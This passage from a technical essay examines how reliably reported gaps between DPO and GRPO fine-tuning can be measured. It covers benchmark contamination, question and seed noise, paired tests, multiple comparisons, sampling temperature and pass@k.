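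The lost gains are more informative than the drops. LIMR scored 10 points above its base model on AIME 2024 but 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. Harder exams usually shrink gains too, but comparing odds roughly allows for that. On AIME 2024, LIMR's odds of a correct answer were 1.7 times its base model's. The same ratio on AIME 2025 would have given LIMR a score of 13.9%, about 6 points above its actual score. The same calculation for Oat-Zero gives a shortfall of almost 4 points.

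These shortfalls amount to only one or two problems on a 30-problem exam, and SimpleRL-Zoo and DeepScaleR kept all or nearly all of their gains. Developers may also have chosen settings or checkpoints that happened to do well on AIME 2024, which would produce the same shortfalls even if the model had never seen the problems.

Contamination is still a plausible part of the explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when given the first 60% of each, but none from AIME 2025. Rescoring the models without those six problems would be a simple check, but researchers would also need to include DPO models with the same starting point to see whether GRPO benefits more than DPO.

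### Cleaner tests and their limits

The simplest remedy is to use a test released after the base model's training data, the DPO preference pairs and the GRPO prompts were all collected. A test that was new to one model, as AIME 2025 was to Qwen2.5, may not be new to later models. New tests can also be too hard to show differences between weak models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 0% on AIME 2025.

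Generated problems can be new every time, and researchers can adjust their difficulty. But random arithmetic problems wouldn't show whether one training method makes a model better at working out how to approach a word problem. If the training and test problems come from the same generator, a high score may only mean that the model has learned the generator's pattern. Changing the numbers in existing problems keeps more of their variety, although a model may still remember how to solve them.

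Overlap filtering removes training examples that share a long run of words with a test problem. It catches copies but can miss a problem whose names and sentence order have been changed, even if the solution is identical. Researchers can apply it to preference pairs and GRPO prompts, but not to the data a released base model has already been trained on. For that reason, *Reasoning or Memorization?* recommends using clean benchmarks and testing several model families.

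## How much of a reported gap is random variation?

Random variation could explain most of the small gaps between DPO and GRPO, but not the largest ones. A score can change depending on which questions the test includes, which answers the model samples, and which training run produced the model. Adding questions, sampling more answers and repeating the training each reduce one of these sources of variation.

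### The questions on the test

A test is a sample from a larger pool of questions that its authors could have chosen. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A score of 30% on the 30 problems of an AIME exam has a standard error of 8.4 points, and a score of 55% on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems has a standard error of 1.4 points. The difference between two such scores on the same test has a standard error about 1.4 times as large if their errors are independent. Researchers usually call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 times its own standard error.

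| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 30% | 8.4 points | 23 points |
| Mohammadi and colleagues' GSM8K sample | 200 | 55% | 3.5 points | 9.8 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 55% | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Full GSM8K test | 1,319 | 55% | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |

Small tests can easily rank models in the wrong order. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

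Greedy decoding does not remove this error. If Mohammadi and colleagues reran their test, their models would give nearly the same answers, but a different model could still do best on another 200 questions.

### Sampling the answers again

When a model samples its answers, a second run of the same test gives a different score. The evaluation seed controls those random choices. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If the model answers question $x$ correctly with probability $p_x$, then

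$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}_x(p_x) + \text{E}_x\left[p_x(1-p_x)\right]$$

where $p$ is the average of all the $p_x$. The first term on the right is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance.

Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 AIME problems, while another always solves the same nine and never the rest. Both average 30%. The first model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, all of it prediction noise. The second model scores exactly 30% every time, but a new exam could contain more or fewer problems it can solve, so its score is just as uncertain. Averaging many runs would reduce the uncertainty only for the first model.

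In *A Sober Look*, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured prediction noise by testing nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 evaluation seeds each. They used AIME 2024, AMC23 (40 problems) and MATH-500. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on the two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC23.

The upper figure of 15 points seems too high for a standard deviation. Independent sampling on 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, the value when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The 15 points may instead be the difference between the lowest and highest of the 20 runs. In the paper's table of later results, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 0 and 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 7. Variation of that size is still enough to reverse many comparisons based on one run.

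Hardware made a difference too. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 points for a 7B model. Small numerical differences between GPUs can change which token a model picks, which may then change the rest of the response. But hardware may not account for the full 8 points. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest scores from five clusters with identical hardware would still differ by about 4 points on average.

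### Reported gains under repeated testing

Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same software for every model in the retest discussed earlier, with ten evaluation seeds for AIME and AMC and three for larger tests. Nine of the published models came from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The table shows how many points each of the nine scored above or below that starting model.

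| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | −4.3 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| L1-Max | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |

The paper concludes that only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the tests. II-Thought and FastCuRL made modest gains, and the others made no significant gains. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. The two L1 models are a special case, because their developers trained them mainly to give shorter answers.

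*A Sober Look* also notes that the gains on AIME 2024 fall within the range of the starting model's own scores. That comparison is too strict, because the starting model's standard deviation of 4.8 points describes a single run, while the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.5 points. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference between the two models' averages, which is more than evaluation seeds alone would usually produce.

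The choice of questions is the better reason to doubt that gain. The starting model's score of 28.7% has a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run. Sampling contributes 4.8 points and the choice of questions about 6.7 ($8.3^2 \approx 4.8^2 + 6.7^2$), and more runs on the same exam cannot reduce the second part. STILL-3 may be better on these 30 problems without being better at competition math, and its gain of only 1.7 points on AIME 2025 is consistent with this.

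We can't tell from this retest whether DPO or GRPO is better, because Hochlehnert and colleagues compared released models with their starting models, and the released models differed in data, rewards and compute. They also tested only one trained version of each model, so their error bars don't include variation between training runs.

### Repeated runs that were identical

In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, the training seed for the GRPO runs controlled which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order, and the sampling of rollouts. Offline DPO has no rollouts to sample, so the seed mainly sets the order of the pairs and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices.

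Researchers have to make sure that changing the seed changes the training. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO using three seeds and got exactly 51.18% on GSM8K each time. PyTorch's DistributedSampler set the order of the examples, and it uses seed 0 unless given another. Li's code did not pass it the training seed, so all three runs used the same pairs in the same order and produced the same model. The bug affected supervised fine-tuning and the offline preference methods.

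After fixing the bug, Li got 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22% with the same three seeds, all lower than the original score. The averages of the other four affected methods also fell, by 0.2 to 4.8 points. The original runs had all used the same data order, which may have happened to suit every method. With the original DPO score, GRPO's lead at 1.5B would have been 6.8 points instead of 8.9.

Li repeated the corrected training at 1.5B and partly at 3B, but not at 7B. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B therefore comes from effectively one run of each method, even though the results table lists standard deviations of zero.

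### Two spreads for the same method

For ordinary DPO on the 1.5B model, the corrected study reports a standard deviation of 0.61 points over three seeds in its main comparison and 2.27 points over five seeds in a separate comparison of 20 DPO variants.

The paper calculates the two standard deviations with different formulas. For DPO, it divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, which gives 0.61. For GRPO, it uses the usual estimate, which divides by one less than the number of runs, and reports 0.57. The usual estimate for DPO is 0.75, so DPO's scores varied somewhat more than GRPO's, although the paper's table makes them look about equally variable.

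A few runs also give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 4.7 points for the 0.75 estimate and from 1.4 to 6.5 points for the 2.27 estimate. Both estimates are therefore compatible with a true standard deviation of about 2 points.

Some of the larger estimate, 2.27 points, may come from something other than training seeds. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses on all five seeds, and links this to the sampler bug. The models answered with greedy decoding, so identical models should give nearly identical answers, yet every variant has a nonzero spread in accuracy. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

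### How many training runs are enough?

Researchers can estimate the number of runs they need from the size of the gap they want to detect. For two methods whose scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, detecting a true gap $\delta$ requires about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call 80% power.

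| Standard deviation between runs | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 9 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 2.27 | 81 runs | 20 runs | 3 runs |
| 4.4 | 304 runs | 76 runs | 12 runs |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known and researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* claims that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point. With the study's standard deviation of 2.27, that would take about 80 runs per method. Five runs per method can reliably detect only gaps of 4 to 5 points. The paper describes the detectable difference as 0.8 standard deviations, but even that would require about 25 runs per method.

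Running each method 81 times would take about 250 GPU-hours at Li's reported training times for the 1.5B model, more than the 235 that Li's entire study used. Most researchers therefore can't show that one method is a point better than the other if training varies this much.

### How much do training runs vary?

Most recent studies of GRPO found less variation than that. *QLPO* (2026) and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) each retrained models on math with three seeds to compare GRPO with a modified version. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used five seeds to train models that answer questions with a search engine. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds to train models on programming problems with a version of GRPO. The table shows the standard deviation between runs in each study.

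| Study | Model size | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QLPO* | 7B | Average of five math tests | 0.5 points |
| *QLPO* | 3B | Average of five math tests | 0.7 points |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B and 7B | Average of six math tests | 0.5 and 0.4 points |
| Ma and colleagues | 3B | Average of seven question-answering tests | 0.8 points |
| Ma and colleagues | 3B | Bamboogle alone, 125 questions | 2.6 to 2.8 points |
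| Zheng and colleagues | 32B | Programming problems | 0.5 points or less |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | Programming problems | 0.7 to 1.0 points |

Averaging over several tests hides much of the variation on each one. In Ma and colleagues' study, the spread on Bamboogle was more than three times the spread of the overall average. Some of the Bamboogle spread probably came from individual answers on a small test rather than lasting differences between the trained models.

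Training can also go wrong only occasionally, so two or three runs may miss the problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35B model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of the drop may reflect formatting. The third run led the researchers to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. All three runs used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how often DPO or GRPO would fail this way.

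Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that three runs give an uncertain estimate of the spread. Their 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Even when scores vary little between seeds, a single seed can put the wrong method ahead if the two are close. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on AIME problems. With seed 42, which was used for the main experiment, Cue-GRPO led 8.6% to 7.6% in pass@1. With the other two seeds, GRPO led by 0.1 and 0.5 points.

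### Comparing the same questions and seeds

Researchers can often detect smaller differences without training more models. Two models tested on the same questions tend to find the same ones hard, so an unusually difficult test lowers both scores. A paired test takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each question first:

$$\text{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{N}}$$

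Here $A$ and $B$ are the two models' results on a question, and their covariance is larger when the models succeed and fail on the same questions.

Suppose model A scores 58% and model B scores 55% on GSM8K. If we ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions, the gap has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a 3-point lead is not significant. But if only A is right on 9% of the questions, only B is right on 6%, and they get the same result on the rest, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the lead is significant.

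Wang shows how much pairing and repeated sampling can lower the smallest significant difference between two models on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. The figures below are for typical pairs of models that solve about half the problems.

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
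| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

The combination works well because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise once the comparison is paired. On MATH-500, Wang found that the paired data error was typically less than half the prediction error. Since Lanchantin and colleagues averaged many answers per problem on that test, the choice of questions probably adds an error of about 1 point or less to their comparisons. An error of that size could explain the 0.6-point difference between online DPO and GRPO, but not the gain from fresher data.

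Researchers can also pair training runs by seed. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained models with GRPO and with VEPO, its modified version of GRPO, using the same three seeds. At 1.5B, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. These leads have a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with about 0.76 if the two sets of scores had varied independently. But pairing didn't help in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, where the differences between matching seeds varied slightly more than they would have if the scores had been independent.

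Pairing runs by seed may reduce random variation less when comparing DPO with GRPO than when comparing two versions of GRPO. A shared seed can give both methods the same prompts in the same order, but offline DPO has no rollouts to match with GRPO's. Researchers can still test both models on the same questions and run a paired test, which only requires saving each model's result on each question.

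### Many comparisons

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely chance alone is to produce a significant result. Li compared 19 DPO variants with ordinary DPO. If none of them differed from it and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 62%. The tests were not independent because they shared baseline runs, so the exact figure would differ, but the risk is still high.

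A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 19 comparisons the p-value must be below 0.0026. In Li's study, ORPO scored 4.1 points above ordinary DPO with a p-value of 0.013, which is significant by the usual threshold but not by the corrected one. Only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO after the correction, and it scored 11.5 points lower.

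Li concludes that researchers gain little by changing the DPO loss, but the results don't rule out useful improvements. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.27, even a real gain of 4 points would usually fail the corrected test. Running ORPO and DPO again with new seeds, as a single planned comparison, would better test whether the 4.1-point difference is real.

Comparing DPO and GRPO across many tests, model sizes and versions of GRPO makes it more likely that some gaps will appear by chance. Sinha and colleagues' 24 category comparisons would produce about one false positive on average at the 5% threshold if there were no real differences. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing one main test and one main comparison before they see the results.

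### Which gaps are larger than the noise?

The table applies these calculations to the math results described earlier. They treat the two models' errors on the test questions as independent, since the published scores don't allow a paired test. They also assume that training runs vary by 2.27 points for both methods, which is cautious because most GRPO studies found smaller spreads. For Li's result, they use the average of three runs per method.

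| Comparison on GSM8K | Gap | Error from questions | Error with training seeds added | Gap divided by total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues, 1.5B | DPO by 6.5 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points | 1.2 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, 3B | DPO by 11 points | 3.1 points | 4.5 points | 2.5 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, 7B | GRPO by 28.5 points | 4.7 points | 5.7 points | 5.0 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, 14B | GRPO by 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 5.4 points | 0.3 |
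| Zeng and Huang, largest gap on v2 | DPO by 3.9 points | 1.9 points | 3.7 points | 1.0 |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 1.5B | GRPO by 8.9 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.3 |

Two of GRPO's leads, 28.5 points at 7B and 8.9 points at 1.5B, are too large to plausibly be noise. DPO's 11-point lead at 3B also exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but it falls short of the roughly 2.6 standard errors required by a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons in the table. The remaining gaps could easily be due to chance. At 1.5B, where the two studies of Qwen2.5-Instruct found opposite winners, only the result in favor of GRPO is clearly larger than the noise.

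## Do temperature and pass@k change which method wins?

The ranking of two models can change when researchers sample answers at a different temperature, or when they count a problem as solved if any of several attempts is correct instead of grading a single attempt. Nobody seems to have published pass@k curves for DPO and GRPO trained from the same model, so most of the evidence comes from studies of reinforcement learning alone.

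### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability $p_i$. Sampling at temperature $T$ changes these probabilities to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one, which is greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, and discards the rest.

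Training often makes a model sharper, meaning it puts more probability on fewer tokens. Suppose a solution has 20 points where one wrong token would ruin the answer. At each point, one model gives the right token a probability of 95% and a sharper model gives it 99%.

| Setting | First model solves it | Sharper model solves it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 36% | 82% | 46 points |
| Temperature 0.6 | 86% | 99% | 13 points |
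| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If two models rank the tokens in the same order but one has a sharper distribution, the sharper one scores higher at temperature 1, even though users of the other could get the same gain by lowering the temperature. This assumes that the right token is always the most probable. When it isn't, lowering the temperature makes the mistake more likely.

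GRPO led by 28.5 points in Mohammadi and colleagues' study and by 8.9 points in Li's. Both studies used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so uniform sharpening alone can't explain these leads.

### Entropy after DPO and GRPO

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. In the example above, it is 0.20 for the first model and 0.06 for the sharper one. It would be zero for a model that always gave one token a probability of 1.

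Lanchantin and colleagues tracked average entropy over the tokens in their training responses. In the math runs, entropy fell substantially with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, but not visibly with offline DPO. They caution that the offline responses did not come from the current model, so the measurement could have missed a fall. Entropy fell less in the chat runs. They tried adding a term to the DPO loss that rewards higher entropy, but found it difficult to keep entropy stable throughout online training.

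If the offline reading is right, the fall in entropy is associated more with fresh data than with either loss. Testing all models at the same temperature would then be a bigger problem when comparing offline DPO with GRPO than when comparing online DPO with GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues tested every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, which are common values for their starting model. Some of online DPO's 5.0-point lead over offline DPO could come from differences in how well those values suited each model.

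GRPO doesn't always lower entropy. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found that entropy fell in all three of their GRPO runs on a 1.5B model, but they note that Kim and colleagues (2026) saw it rise in two larger models already trained for reasoning.

### How much do the settings matter?

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models at temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. They also varied top-p from 0 to 1, with the temperature fixed at 0.8. Accuracy changed by up to 15 points across temperatures and by up to 8 points across top-p values. Higher temperatures tended to raise peak scores but make results less stable, while higher top-p values improved scores without reducing stability.

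These ranges include some evaluation noise, even though each score is an average over several seeds. If each average has a standard error of 1.6 points, the best and worst scores across eleven temperatures would differ by about 5 points even if temperature had no effect.

Models also respond differently to the same change in temperature. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a base model's accuracy dropped at temperatures above 1, where its text became less coherent, while the version trained with reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable.

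Published scores often come from different settings. LIMR and Oat-Zero both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but LIMR was tested at a temperature of 0.4 and Oat-Zero at 0. Both tests limited responses to about 3,000 tokens, while many others allowed 32,768. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that tight limits lowered accuracy because responses were cut off before they were finished. If models trained with DPO and GRPO typically write responses of different lengths, a tight limit will penalize the model that writes more.

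### One shared temperature or the best for each model?

A shared temperature makes sense when developers already know which temperature they will use in deployment. It also gives researchers less room to pick favorable results, provided they choose it before seeing any scores. But it may suit one model better than another.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping that model's values fixed across tests. This seems fairer for comparing how capable the trained models are, but the tuning has to use problems outside the final test. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the best of eleven equally good temperatures would score about 2.5 points above their average by luck, and a model with noisier scores would gain more.

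The best temperature can also depend on how many attempts the test allows. Random variation mostly adds errors when the model gets one attempt, but it can help when the model gets 256 and only one has to be correct. A temperature tuned for single answers may therefore be too low for pass@256.

### Counting several attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. The standard unbiased estimate is

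$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, 23% of the possible sets of eight contain neither correct answer, so the estimate of pass@8 is 77%. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the simpler formula would give 66%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1, so a pass@k curve is least certain at its largest $k$.

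Changing $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, while model B always solves four of them and never solves the rest. B leads at pass@1, 40% to 30%, but with two independent attempts per problem, A's expected score rises to 51% while B's stays at 40%.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
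| 2 | 51% | 40% |
| 4 | 76% | 40% |
| 8 | 94% | 40% |

Model B wins with one attempt, but Model A wins with two or more. A programmer who can run unit tests on every attempt would prefer A, while someone who needs a single answer and can't check it would do better with B.

### Do base models overtake trained ones?

Yue and colleagues found such reversals between base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Most of their math models came from a project that applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 and Llama base models. The trained models won at $k = 1$, but the base models passed them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math test, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The GRPO version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

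The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
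| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

At $k = 256$, the GRPO model's score fell relative to the base model's as training continued. After 150 steps, the GRPO model was less than a point behind on Omni-MATH and a point ahead on MATH500. After 450 steps, it was 5.2 points behind on Omni-MATH. Whether DPO or GRPO wins at large $k$ could therefore depend on when training stops.

Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, though not DPO. Pass@256 on the held-out Omni-MATH problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. GRPO's scores come from the model at 150 steps, so longer runs might have shown larger drops.

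Formatting may exaggerate the contrast. The base model often formatted its responses badly, and its 34.5% on MATH500 is far below the 64.6% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for it. Bad formatting would inflate GRPO's lead at $k = 1$ but matter less with 256 attempts, because the model has many chances to get the format right. It doesn't explain why GRPO fell behind at large $k$.

Temperature doesn't fully explain why a GRPO model can trail its base model on pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the GRPO model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which on AMC23 meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. This improved its pass@k slightly, but it still trailed the base model.

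### The dispute over lost diversity

Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for the same effect and concluded that reinforcement learning does not consistently reduce diversity. The table shows each model's change from its starting point, in percentage points, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +6.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
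| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | +3.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| S1.1-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | +7.8 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

They argue that pass@k fell only where pass@1 also fell, but their results include exceptions. On AIME 2024, II-Thought gained 2.5 points in pass@1 and lost 3.6 in pass@10. DeepScaleR and II-Thought, the two reinforcement-learning models with clear gains at one attempt, lost all or nearly all of those gains at ten attempts. This looks like the early part of the curves in Yue and colleagues' study, where the base models moved ahead only at larger $k$. The two studies' results therefore conflict much less than their conclusions do.

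S1.1-7B learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and its advantage grew with more attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every $k$. Offline DPO might similarly teach solutions that the base model would almost never find, because its preferred responses often come from stronger models, while online DPO and GRPO depend on what the model samples itself. Nobody seems to have tested this possibility with pass@k.

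### The version of GRPO matters too

In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with several group sizes and versions of GRPO. The scores below are averages over six math tests.

| Training | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
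| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| DAPO | 8 | 39.4% | 69.3% |
| CISPO | 8 | 39.5% | 73.2% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

GRPO's group size changed pass@1 by only 3 points but pass@256 by 11. A hypothetical DPO model that scored 37% on pass@1 and 70% on pass@256 would be about level with GRPO on pass@1, whether GRPO used groups of two or eight. On pass@256, it would beat GRPO by 6 points at a group size of eight and lose by 5 at a group size of two.

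Plyusov and colleagues attribute the dip at medium group sizes to rare solutions that the model fails to sample. Suppose it solves a problem with probability $\mu$, and an unusual correct method accounts for a probability $\tau$ of that. The chance that a group of $N$ gives a training signal but doesn't contain the unusual method is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, this is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. In such groups, GRPO reinforces the common methods, partly at the expense of the unusual one. Small groups avoid this mainly because they more often give no signal. That could explain why a model trained with groups of two keeps the base model's coverage, but not why it scored 4.5 points higher.

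F-GRPO gives less weight to prompts the model already solves often, which raised pass@256 by 6 points without extra rollouts. Another variant, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), improved average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO on three models, with similar pass@1.

The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. The penalty helped in Plyusov and colleagues' runs. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also found that GRPO without it gained accuracy on single answers but lost coverage at $k = 256$. But Yue and colleagues got a much lower pass@128 with a small penalty than with none. This matters for comparisons with DPO because many GRPO runs have no KL penalty.

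Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, link the narrowing to a balance in GRPO's update. In each group, the total weight pushing correct answers up equals the total weight pushing wrong ones down. When they cut the weight on correct answers to a tenth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed level with its base model at $k = 256$, whereas with ordinary GRPO it fell below the base model on two of three tests. The change also made late training less stable. DPO's update has the same balance, so if this explanation is right, online DPO may narrow a model much as GRPO does.

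### What pass@k measures

Pass@k depends only on how often a model solves each problem. Rath and colleagues point out that two models with the same success rates have the same pass@k, even if one finds several different solutions and the other repeats a single one.

One study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own shortest correct answer to each question. GRPO won on pass@1, 63.4% to 57.1%, but pass@32 was almost the same, at 96.9% for GRPO and 97.2% for rejection sampling. GRPO's correct solutions were about 15% less varied, measured by the share of distinct three-word sequences, but this difference did not show up in pass@32.

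An easy test also leaves little room for a gap when scores are near 97%. On 100 harder MATH-500 problems, GRPO led DPO significantly at one and two attempts, but not at four or more. The starting model scored above both trained models at every $k$, although its lead over GRPO was not significant. GRPO came out ahead of DPO by dropping less from the starting model's score, which the researchers could see only because they had tested that model too.

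Pass@k can fall even if variety within each problem doesn't. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes with only one accepted path. After GRPO, its pass@1 was 65.6% to 75.8%, depending on group size, and its pass@256 was only 67.3% to 76.9%. Extra attempts hardly helped, so the model must have solved most mazes either almost always or almost never, as model B did in the earlier example.

Guessing inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question gives a pass@8 of 90%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would reach 0.8% at $k = 8$, but 23% at $k = 256$ and 64% at $k = 1{,}024$. A model with more varied answers gains more from guessing because its guesses cover more possibilities.

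To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that seemed easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain most of the base models' success, though the AIME counts are too small to rank the two models. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests.

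### Evidence that includes DPO

The closest evidence on DPO comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which measured how diverse the responses of two series of models were after supervised fine-tuning, then after DPO, then after reinforcement learning. In the series trained to reason at length, most of the diversity disappeared during supervised fine-tuning. In the ordinary instruction-following series, diversity fell mainly during DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced it further. DPO slightly increased diversity on a few math and code tasks.

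These results show that DPO can make a model's responses less varied, but not whether it does so more than GRPO. Reinforcement learning started from the DPO model, so the two methods had different starting points. The experiments also measured how much responses differ, which doesn't determine pass@k.

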